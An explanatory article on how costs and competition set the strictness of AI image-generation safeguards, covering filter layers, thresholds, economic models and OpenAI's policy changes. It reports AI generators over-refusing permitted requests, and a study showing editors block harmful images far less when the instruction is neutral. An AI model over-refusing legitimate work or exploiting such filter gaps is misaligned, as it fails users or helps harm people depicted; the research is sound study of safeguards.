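# How commercial pressure shapes the strictness of image-generation safeguards

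## What image-generation safeguards are and what it means to loosen them

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description or alters a picture the user supplies. Most people use one through a chatbot or an app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. All of these companies withhold some of the pictures that users ask for. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops an image generator from producing or delivering certain images. Safeguards range from filtering the model's training data to checking the finished picture. Loosening a safeguard means letting through images that the same service would earlier have withheld, and tightening it means the reverse. Companies have done both many times since 2022. Users, rivals, rights holders, payment firms and governments push these decisions in different directions.

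### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a stranger on a beach and asks to change the stranger's clothes. The user may want to add a winter coat as a joke, or may want *nudification*, the use of AI to alter a photograph so that a clothed person appears nude or nearly so. A hosted service runs the model on the company's own computers and sends back only the result, so the company can check the request at several points.

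Safeguards begin with the user's account. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), children under 13 may not use the company's products, and users who appear to be under 18 get tighter limits. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, safeguards and test results, and this one accompanied the image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025. Businesses that build their own products on the model through its developer interface, or API, may have to verify their organisation, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide. Account checks determine which rules apply and identify whom the company can ban, without examining any images. They cost little per image, though each extra step probably loses some customers.

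OpenAI next compares the uploaded photo with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM, sexual images of children), using software from the child-protection organisation Thorn. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them and bans the account. A *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, then predicts whether the photo shows a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. At the 2025 launch OpenAI allowed no edits to realistic photos of children, and it designed the classifier to answer "child" whenever a picture contained both a child and an adult. A toddler in the background of the beach photo could have stopped any edit, even adding a winter coat. In OpenAI's test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the realistic children but recognised only 78% of the realistic adults as adults. Classifiers of this kind are cheap enough that OpenAI offers developers a general-purpose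 one for free, according to its *Moderation* guide. The larger drawback is that the service wrongly refuses to edit some adults' photos.

A language model then reads the instruction. In ChatGPT, the chat model can decline to start the image tool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes another model that examines the instruction and the photo together, which matters for edits because each may look innocent alone. This layer catches stated intent before the company pays to generate an image, but it adds computation to every request, including harmless ones.

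Safeguards on image editing seem to depend far more on the wording of the instruction than on the photo. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several editing systems with 5,940 pairs of image and instruction. Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of the instructions with harmful intent. When the image was harmful but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%.

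A service can rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. A language model replaces the user's wording before the image model receives it, and OpenAI's API reference *Images* lists a field for the revised text. Rewriting can let through a harmless request that sounds alarming, but the user may get a different picture from the one requested. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmless prompts that touched on illegal activities. Refusals by DALL-E 3, OpenAI's earlier generator, fell from 74% to 3% in ChatGPT, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

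The image model then draws the picture. What it can draw depends partly on its training data, from which OpenAI filters some explicit material. A model trained on few images of nude bodies tends to draw them badly, whatever the user types. The operator pays for this layer before release and cannot adjust it afterwards without more training. So when a service changes what it allows from one week to the next, the operator has almost certainly changed another layer.

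OpenAI's monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it, and catches harmful content that was not evident from the prompt. Refusing at this stage is the most expensive option, because the company has already paid to generate the image. OpenAI charges developers between $0.006 and $0.211 for a square image from its GPT Image 2 model, depending on quality. The check adds to the expense. By OpenAI's count in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with its generators. At that volume, a check that cost a tenth of a cent per image would cost more than $3 million a week.

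Image generators rely on filters more for some subjects than for others. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. When the prompts sought hateful content, one of the model's two versions drew something harmless 87.7% of the time, and the filters blocked another 11.9%. When they sought sexual content, the same version drew something harmless only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked another 89.1%. If OpenAI switched off those filters and changed nothing else, users would notice the biggest difference in sexual images.

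OpenAI labels images that pass its checks with C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These labels don't prevent misuse by themselves, but they help people recognise the images as AI-generated later, and they add little to the cost of making them. The company also reviews use after the fact. For biological misuse, it combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern. This review can catch users whose individual requests look harmless, but the company must keep records and pay staff, who cost more per case than software.

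A request to add a winter coat to a photo would probably be allowed. When Yang and colleagues tried harmless edits on 200 ordinary photographs, Google's system blocked 3.6% of the edits and OpenAI's blocked 0.7%.

### Strict about what, for whom and where

*Strictness* is how much a deployed service refuses in practice. It varies along several dimensions, so one launch can loosen safeguards for some types of content and tighten them for others. In its March 2025 launch, OpenAI became more permissive about violence in fiction and art than it had been with DALL-E, but it also added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist.

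Safeguards separately restrict who may appear in an image. The same launch replaced DALL-E's block on public figures with a right to opt out. Google gives developers a dedicated setting for this, and its *Vertex AI V1 API* reference lists options that allow everybody, adults only or no people at all. The adults-only option can hinder legitimate businesses. In *Request allowlist access for personGeneration*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Brazilian maker of personalised picture books asks for permission to draw children from photos that their parents supply.

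Safeguards can also depend on whether a user pays. Google let only paying Gemini users generate pictures of people until February 2025, when it opened the feature to most free users, according to *Gemini's Free Version Just Removed a Major Limitation* (2025). In January 2026, by contrast, xAI limited Grok's image tool on the social network X to paying subscribers.

*Geoblocking* means applying a restriction only to users in certain countries, as xAI did that same month with edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Google has done something similar for video. In *Blocked images although they contain no human*, Basauri complained that Google's tool would not animate a bronze lion or a wig. The reply on the forum was that Google blocks the animation of anything with human-like features in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa.

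The last dimension is whether people use the model through the consumer app or the developer interface (API). When OpenAI brought its 2025 generator to the API, it let developers choose a "low" setting with less restrictive filtering, an option ChatGPT users did not get. Cheng and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 refused 51.7% of their harmless prompts in ChatGPT and 18.5% through the API. They suspected that OpenAI had set stricter filters for the general public, but they could not see the filters. The API may not always be less strict. In *API Issue*, a developer complains that GPT Image 2 on the "low" setting blocks requests that succeed in ChatGPT. This is one person's experience, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested hundreds of prompts, but their test is old and used a model that OpenAI retired in May 2026.

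### Policy, threshold and practice

News reports about a company "changing its rules" can refer to any of three things. The *usage policy* is the company's written statement of what users may make. The *classifier threshold* is the risk score above which an automated filter blocks a request or an image. *Practice* is what users actually receive.

OpenAI's guide for developers shows how a threshold works. Its classifier gives each input a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the input belongs there. A frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. An operator that blocks violence at 0.8 would stop this frame and one that blocks at 0.9 would let it through, though both could publish the same policy against violent images. Google used to offer developers a similar choice for Imagen, its earlier image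 model. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* warned that the loosest of the three settings might increase objectionable content.

Strictness can also change when the policy and the threshold stay the same. OpenAI keeps upgrading its classifier and warns developers that rules based on the old scores may need recalibrating. If the new version scores the war film at 0.78, a filter set at 0.8 stops blocking it.

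A company's written policy can be a poor guide to what its image generator will do. Yang and colleagues compared policy with practice for 11 types of risky content. By their reading, OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibits the political category and Google's does not address it. When they requested edits to risky political images, OpenAI's system carried out 70.4% and Google's 34.8%. Some of those edits were harmless in themselves, such as cropping or blurring, so the figures do not measure violations, but OpenAI's system was the more permissive of the two on these requests despite its stricter written policy.

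Outsiders can read the policy and test the service, but they rarely see the threshold for blocking an image. When OpenAI's API blocks one, the response may include the broad category and whether the problem was in the request or the result, but it does not include OpenAI's internal scores. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a sudden rise in refusals comes from a lower threshold, a retrained classifier or a new instruction to the chat model.

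### Missed harm and over-refusal

A filter can fail by letting through an image that the company's rules forbid (a missed harmful image) or by blocking a request that they allow (an *over-refusal*). A company would fix an over-refusal by enforcing its rules more accurately. Google's rules forbid the picture-book maker's request, so blocking it is neither kind of failure, and the book maker needs Google to change a rule or grant an exception.

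Both failures are common. *FVH-Bench* (2026) asked eleven generators for functionally harmful images, which could serve a harmful purpose even if they don't look violent or sexual. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as a request to depict Bangladesh's social environment toward women.

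Moving a threshold trades one failure for the other. If a filter blocks every request whose score reaches a threshold *t*, the two error rates are

- missed harm = the share of forbidden requests that score below *t*
- over-refusal = the share of permitted requests that score *t* or more

As *t* falls, the first share falls or stays the same, and the second rises or stays the same. Because most requests are harmless, a stricter threshold can add many more over-refusals than the number of forbidden images it stops. Suppose a filter receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. At one threshold, it misses 5% of the forbidden requests and blocks 1% of the permitted ones, which makes 50 missed images and 9,990 over-refusals. At a lower threshold, it misses 2% and blocks 3%, which makes 20 missed images and 29,970 over-refusals. The stricter setting wrongly refuses 666 more requests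 for each additional forbidden image it stops.

Adding a safeguard layer has much the same effect as lowering a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI published figures for one such layer, refusals by the chat model. It took testers' attempts to get unsafe images from its new generator and replayed them with and without these refusals. The refusals reduced the share of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, over-refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. The layer made little difference on prompts that reflected real-world use, where unsafe results fell from 7.1% to 6.8% and over-refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. The trade-off is steepest near the edge of the rules, where artists, satirists and people with bad intentions make similar requests.

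A better classifier can partly avoid the trade-off between refusing permitted requests and allowing forbidden ones. If it gives forbidden requests higher scores and permitted ones lower scores, the two groups overlap less and the operator can reduce both errors. Cheng and colleagues found that, across five systems, the safer ones generally refused more harmless requests (a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would be perfect). But DALL-E 3, used through the API, refused fewer harmless prompts than Google's Imagen 3 (18.5% against 29.1%) and responded safely to more harmful ones (67.4% against 57.5%). The researchers judged harmlessness by one standard for all the companies, so some of what they count as over-refusal may be a company enforcing a stricter rule.

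This makes a company's claim of improvement hard to interpret unless the company reports both errors. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported that forbidden pictures reached the user in 1.09% of its adversarial tests, down from 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the 2025 card, the 2026 card gives no over-refusal rate, so readers cannot tell whether the filters became more accurate or just stricter.

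### Who controls each layer

The company runs every safeguard layer described so far. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever runs a copy takes over most decisions about safeguards from the company.

| Layer | Hosted service | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | The developer | The developer, until someone trains the model further |
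| Account and age checks | The company that runs the service | Absent unless the person running the model adds them |
| Checks on the prompt and uploaded photo | The company, which may offer its business customers a looser setting | The person running the model |
| Check on the finished image | The company | The person running the model |
| Watermark | The company | The person running the model |
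| Logs and bans | The company | No outside party, if the model runs on a private machine |

Yang and colleagues could measure the difference directly because the Chinese company Alibaba offers its Qwen image editor in both hosted and open-weight versions. The hosted version blocked 6.8% of all requests and 61.9% of those involving unsafe sexual images. The blocks appeared as unexplained error messages, so the researchers had to infer that a filter caused them, but the concentration of blocks on sexual images makes that likely. They then ran the same 5,940 requests through the open-weight model on their own machines, and it blocked none.

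Some developers of open-weight models provide a filter. Cheng and colleagues ran Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an optional checker for finished images, and it refused only 3% of harmful prompts, mainly because the checker concentrates on sexual content. The researchers had to switch the checker on themselves, and other users can leave it off. A developer also can't tighten the checker's rules for people who already have a copy, whereas a company that runs a hosted service can change the filters for all its users in an afternoon.

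## How a company's costs determine what it blocks

A company that runs a hosted image generator can change its filters quickly, but every setting leaves some missed harm and some over-refusal. If the company cared only about money, it would pick the setting at which the two errors together cost it least. Let *B* be the company's loss from wrongly blocking a permitted request, including the chance that the user gives up and goes elsewhere. Let *H* be its loss from letting a harmful image through, including legal bills and damage to its reputation. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average and allowing it costs *pH*. Blocking is cheaper when

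- *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*
- which rearranges to *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 5 cents and *H* is $2, the company should block any request with more than a 2.4% chance of being harmful. Most requests just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them still costs the company less on average than allowing them.

The rule comes from machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets it out for any classifier whose two kinds of error have different costs, and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. The bank loses the full payment if it approves a fraud, so the right threshold depends on the size of the payment. The threshold for blocking an image should likewise be lower for a fake nude of a famous singer than for a gory monster, because the nude could cost the company far more.

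OpenAI's adversarial tests of Images 2.5 are consistent with this. One version let through 0.52% of attempts at sexual images and 2.86% of attempts at images that assist wrongdoing. But wrongdoing may be harder to recognise, and the number of test prompts varied by category.

A filter's score is often not a true probability, so a score of 0.86 for violence doesn't necessarily mean an 86% chance that the picture breaks the rules. Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that an operator can work around this by testing different cut-offs on labelled examples, as long as the filter ranks riskier requests higher. The free moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. Developers who use the flag accept OpenAI's cut-off, but they can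 instead use the score to set a cut-off that suits their own costs.

### An illustrative million requests

Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and can choose between two filter settings. The strict setting catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests. The loose setting catches 80% and wrongly blocks 1%.

| Setting | Harmful images missed | Permitted requests blocked | Total cost if *B* = $0.05 and *H* = $2 | Total cost if *B* = $0.10 and *H* = $2 |
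|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 49,500 | $3,475 | $5,950 |
| Loose | 2,000 | 9,900 | $4,495 | $4,990 |

The strict setting stops 1,500 more harmful images but wrongly blocks 39,600 more permitted requests, or 26.4 for each additional harmful image it stops. It is therefore cheaper only if *H* is more than 26.4 times *B*. When *B* is $0.05, *H* must exceed $1.32.

Now suppose a rival launches a looser service. Refused users have a better alternative, so *B* doubles to $0.10. The strict setting is then cheaper only if *H* exceeds $2.64. A company with an *H* of $2 would switch from the strict setting to the loose one, even though the images are just as harmful as before.

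The share of harmful requests matters as much as the costs. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. If 2% of requests were harmful, the $1.32 would fall to about $0.65. A service known for lax safeguards may attract more people who want harmful images, which should push it back towards strictness if it pays for the harm.

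Companies rarely publish *B* or *H*, but their choices provide some evidence of both. In adversarial tests OpenAI published in 2025, refusals by the chat model cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. If both figures refer to the same set of requests, OpenAI accepted about five wrongful refusals for each unsafe image it avoided. That makes financial sense only if an unsafe image costs OpenAI at least five times as much as a wrongful refusal. The true ratio could be much higher, because harmful requests are rarer in ordinary use than in adversarial tests.

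### What moves the two costs

Competitors mostly affect *B*, because a refusal costs the company little when every other service would refuse too, and a lot when the user can quickly get the picture elsewhere. *B* also depends on who the user is. Refusing a paying subscriber puts the subscription at risk, while refusing a free user saves the company the cost of generating the picture. Elkan shows that if wrongly refusing someone costs no more than correctly serving them, the cheapest policy is to refuse everyone. This may be true of some free users, which could be one reason companies restrict certain image features to subscribers.

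Scandals, lawsuits and fines raise *H*. Because companies don't pay separately for each harmful image, *H* is an average, equal to the chance that someone traces an image back to the company multiplied by the loss if they do. Suppose one missed image in 10,000 leads to a loss of $10,000. Then *H* is $1, and a company with a *B* of $0.05 would choose the loose setting. If journalists or regulators traced one image in 5,000 instead, *H* would be $2 and the company would choose the strict setting. Watermarks should also raise *H*, since they make it easier to show which company's generator made a picture.

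A company can easily misjudge *H* because the losses are rare and large. After a year without one, managers may conclude that harmful images cost them almost nothing, while over-refusals bring complaints every day. I expect this to make companies loosen their safeguards between scandals, though that is a guess about managers, not a result of the model.

### The person in the picture

The company bears the costs described so far. But when someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate, most of the harm falls on the classmate, who is probably not a customer.

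Economists call a harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies will underinvest in preventing such harms. They gave the example of a possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

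Customer demand gives companies less reason to prevent nudification than to prevent faulty brakes. Drivers want working brakes for their own safety, so carmakers lose sales if their brakes fail, and this pressure also protects pedestrians. A person who asks for a fake nude wants the harmful image, so a service that refuses is less attractive to them.

Let *E* be the harm to other people that the company does not pay for, and let *U* be what a user loses from a wrongful refusal, beyond the company's own loss. Counting everyone's losses, the best threshold is

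(*B* + *U*)/(*B* + *U* + *H* + *E*)

The company's threshold, *B*/(*B* + *H*), is looser than this whenever *E*/*H* is greater than *U*/*B*. For example, *B* might still be $0.05 and *H* still $2, with a wrongful refusal costing the user $1 and a fake nude doing $500 of uncompensated harm to the person depicted. The best threshold is then about 0.2%, but the company's is 2.4%, so the company allows many requests that it should block.

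The same formula can show that a company is too strict. Suppose a political cartoon might embarrass the company but harms nobody else, so that *E* is zero. The best threshold is then about 34%, but the company still uses 2.4%, so it blocks far too many cartoons. Private incentives may therefore lead the same service to refuse too much satire and too little nudification.

Laws can narrow the gap by turning *E* into *H*, for instance by making the company compensate the people depicted. Askell and colleagues describe how Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, which others could use to violate people's privacy. They argue that without liability or regulation, safeguards against such misuse may cost a company more to build than it gains from them, even if it would prefer that nobody misused its product.

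### Racing on safety

A rival with looser safeguards raises *B*, but that rival is making the same calculation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competitors react to one another in a race to build the first very powerful AI, a race that could end in disaster.

The model has *n* teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values another team's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

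Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

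*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The model fits image generators only loosely. No company wins the image market permanently, and a bad picture doesn't end the competition. A company can also tighten a filter after a mistake, but it would have no such chance after the kind of disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. The main argument still applies, though, because each company gains from being slightly less careful than its rivals, and others bear part of the harm. Companies can also see what their rivals allow, since users post the results.

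Askell and colleagues describe the outcome as a collective action problem. If every company cuts back on safety, they all keep roughly the same market position but sell riskier products. A company that tightens alone faces the higher *B*, but companies that tightened together would not. Some races of this kind are good for the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, which hurt companies but help customers, and contrast them with pollution, where the companies' rivalry harms everyone else. Competition to stop refusing harmless requests looks like a price war, while competition to allow sexual images of real people looks like pollution.

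There are good reasons to doubt that a race will always happen. Askell and colleagues assume that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that late entrants often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from early market entry, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies pay for failures. If the same is true of image generators, a high enough *H* can stop the race even if competition stays fierce.

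More recent models disagree about what drives a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms that share a risk of disaster race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance to be safer. The difference probably matters for any informal truce on image safeguards, because companies could keep one only if they could see each other cheating.

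Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one provider's language model. Accidents raise a firm's costs, so a firm that prevents them can take sales from its rivals. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The provider may invest too little, because the firms keep part of the benefit of its investment.

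This conflicts with the racing models less than it seems to. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. That resembles making a filter more accurate, so that it blocks fewer acceptable images and lets through fewer harmful ones. The racing models describe something closer to changing the filter's threshold. Competition could well push companies to improve their filters and set them more loosely at the same time. Tsoy also assumes that firms bear the cost of accidents, which fails when the victim is a stranger.

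When Cheng and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, it refused far more often in ChatGPT than through the API. For harmless prompts that touched on individuals' privacy, the refusal rate was 88% in ChatGPT and 7.5% through the API. Tsoy's split between the provider and its business customers may help explain the gap. A picture from another firm's app has that firm's name on it, so OpenAI's *H* may be lower. The chat model's extra layer of refusals could also account for much of the difference.

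### Advertising and subscriptions

How a company earns money also affects *B*. The closest theory concerns social media. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a single platform that chooses which posts to remove to maximise its revenue.

In the model, users range evenly from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. Their enjoyment of posting rises with extremeness at a rate *α*. Everyone gets a benefit *v* from reading but dislikes posts more extreme than their own. The platform removes all posts more extreme than a cut-off, which drives away the most extreme users but may attract milder ones. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it tries to attract as many users as possible. A subscription platform chooses a fee as well as a cut-off.

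If *α* is small enough for both platforms to moderate, the advertising platform sets its cut-off at √(2*v*) and the subscription platform at √(2*v*/3). When *v* is 0.25, the advertising platform removes posts above 0.71, while the subscription platform is much stricter and removes posts above 0.41. The subscription platform can attract mild users with a lower fee and cleaner content. But it moderates in fewer circumstances, because when extreme users care enough about posting, it does better to charge them a high fee and remove nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore expect subscription platforms to have either the most extreme content or the least.

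With *v* at 0.25 and *α* at 0.2, the calculated best cut-off for users overall is 0.61, so the advertising platform is too loose and the subscription platform too strict. The calculation counts only the platform's users, so it leaves out anyone without an account who appears in a fake nude made by someone else. Including such people would favour a stricter cut-off.

They also find that a subscription platform always wants a perfect filter if it costs nothing. An advertising platform may prefer a worse one even when a perfect one is free, because the filter's mistakes let some extreme users stay, and the platform earns money from them too. Executives who blame bad content on imperfect technology may therefore have little reason to improve it.

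The evidence for the theory is thin. Liu and colleagues collected the policies of 103 social media platforms and paid people to rate them. Only two did no moderation, and both relied on subscriptions. Platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. The researchers call these findings inconclusive, and written policies can differ a lot from what a platform enforces.

I doubt that the results apply directly to private image generators. In the model, strictness is profitable because it spares other users from seeing unpleasant posts. People who make pictures in a private chat don't see each other's work, so a refusal annoys the customer without benefiting other users. Subscriptions could then favour looser filters, because each refusal risks losing a subscriber. The theory fits better when a generator is part of a social network and its pictures appear in a public feed.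 Even there, it assumes that advertisers pay nearly as much to appear beside extreme content as beside mild content.

### What the costs leave out

Some people at these companies care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven in much of their analysis, but they don't find this assumption plausible. They point out that staff at technology companies have shown concern about the social effects of their work. They think motives other than profit usually favour responsible development and rarely oppose it.

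That seems too optimistic for image generators. A founder who believes that adults should be able to make any legal picture and that refusals amount to censorship would accept a higher *H* than a profit-seeking manager would. Another founder might refuse to offer erotic images no matter how much they would earn.

The model is more useful if it leaves out these motives and limits *B* and *H* to costs that outsiders could in principle measure, such as lost users, legal bills and fines. An angry engineer's resignation could count as part of *H*, for example, but if the two costs included anything that anyone at the company cares about, the model would fit every decision and therefore explain none of them. A company that keeps a rule even when the measurable costs come to favor changing it is probably acting on conviction.

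Sexual images of children are the clearest case. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from a company that makes AI video and image tools, describes a "strict boundary" against any sexual content involving children. Runway permanently removes the accounts of users who cross it and, where appropriate, reports them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An absolute rule like this would stay the same however large *B* became. The cost model could represent the rule with an enormous *H* and a threshold close to zero, but it would still predict that a company would loosen the rule slightly if a rival made refusals expensive enough.

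A company enforcing an absolute rule still has to choose a threshold, even with a specialised classifier such as the one in Hive's *CSAM Detection*. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* compares two ways to build a CSAM filter. Developers can train it on real abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most cases, or combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined method can miss abuse images that show no face or no explicit nudity.

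A company that wants to catch almost all child sexual abuse material (CSAM) also has to block many innocent pictures of children, which frustrates customers as other mistaken blocks do. OpenAI's 2025 ban on editing realistic photos of children, for example, stopped parents from adding a party hat to a birthday photo. A company could relax a ban like that to please parents without changing its rule against CSAM.

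## How competition has loosened the rules of closed services

If refusing requests loses a company more business once a less strict rival appears, we would expect the company to loosen its own safeguards soon afterward. OpenAI is the best test case because it has run image generators since 2022 and has given dates and reasons for most of its changes.

### DALL-E 2 and its first rivals

In spring 2022, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that early users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. It asked users not to share realistic pictures of faces while it studied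 the model's biases.

On 21 June, OpenAI lifted its limit on sharing faces, letting testers share realistic ones as long as the people did not exist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022), the company had feared fraud with fake images of celebrities and politicians, but it now believed it could block attempts to depict public figures. The low violation rate in May probably did more to persuade OpenAI than competition, since neither Midjourney nor Stable Diffusion, soon DALL-E's best-known rivals, was open to the public yet.

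Midjourney opened to the public in mid-July 2022. On 20 July, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waitlist over the coming weeks. At 1,000 people a week, that would have taken 19 years. Those invited would get some free credits, each good for one prompt, and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI had probably been preparing a paid launch of this size for longer than a week, so the timing alone does not show that competition prompted it.

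In July 2022, OpenAI still rejected uploaded photos that contained realistic faces, as it explained in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. In September, OpenAI began letting users upload and edit photos of real people who had consented.

In a message to users reproduced in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), OpenAI gave two reasons for allowing these edits. Users had asked for the feature, including a reconstructive surgeon who wanted to show patients their likely results and people who wanted to edit the backgrounds of family photos. OpenAI also said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content and raised fewer false alarms. The business news site Verdict placed the decision in the context of growing competition from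 less restrictive services. But some of the demand was older than the competition. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*, OpenAI had included the feature in an early test version and then removed it.

About a week later, OpenAI ended the waitlist. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), it reported 1.5 million active users and more than 2 million new images a day, and again credited safer filters. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* put the decision in the context of the arrival of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The Washington Post's *AI can now create any image in seconds* (2022) reported that newer companies, some of which had opened their code for anyone to copy, had made it harder for OpenAI to lead by example. These competitors also weakened the case for caution, because a refusal prevents no harm if the user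 gets the same picture elsewhere.

### The 2023 block on public figures

A year later, OpenAI made its block on public figures stricter, although people could still use Midjourney and Stable Diffusion instead. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, in which about 3,500 images showed public figures. Some appeared even when the user had not named anyone.

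OpenAI responded with several overlapping safeguards. ChatGPT refused some requests, and OpenAI extended its list of blocked names. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts. For example, it replaced Kim Jong-un's name with "a political leader" in a request for a picture of him playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. A classifier then checked the finished image for public figures.

In a test with 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures, the early version showed one in 2.5% of its images and the launch version in none. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from the trial that had been likely to produce public figures. The launch version refused 62.8% of them and drew a public figure for about 0.7%. These prompts were less explicit than the artificial ones, so the block probably stopped some people who had not wanted a public figure.

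OpenAI said it introduced the new measures because a recent increase in AI images of public figures had raised concerns about misinformation, consent and misrepresentation. The company was willing to refuse many requests to address those concerns, even though users could go to rivals.

For the same release, OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexual content. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. Relaxing them also gave OpenAI more training data, and neither of these reasons for the change involves a rival company.

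### What changed in March 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Joanne Jang, who wrote the May 2022 update and by then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the new rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm.

The biggest change was probably that ChatGPT would now draw adult public figures unless they opted out. It would still refuse sexual pictures of them and photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. Jang wrote that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let people decide for themselves. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison (2025) wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out.

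OpenAI also began to allow hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, provided the picture did not clearly praise an extremist cause. For example, a history teacher could ask for a swastika for a lesson on Nazi propaganda. The third change was to allow requests about physical traits that the older system had refused, such as "make this person heavier" or "make this person's eyes look more Asian". Jang thought these refusals implied that the traits were offensive.

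The rules on children became stricter in at least one respect. In 2022, OpenAI gave editing family photos, many of which include children, as a reason to accept pictures of real people. In 2025 it banned edits to realistic photos of children, though users could still ask for a realistic picture of an invented child. OpenAI also tuned its classifier to treat borderline cases as children, which meant wrongly blocking some young-looking adults. Its refusal to imitate living artists, by contrast, was already in place for DALL-E 3.

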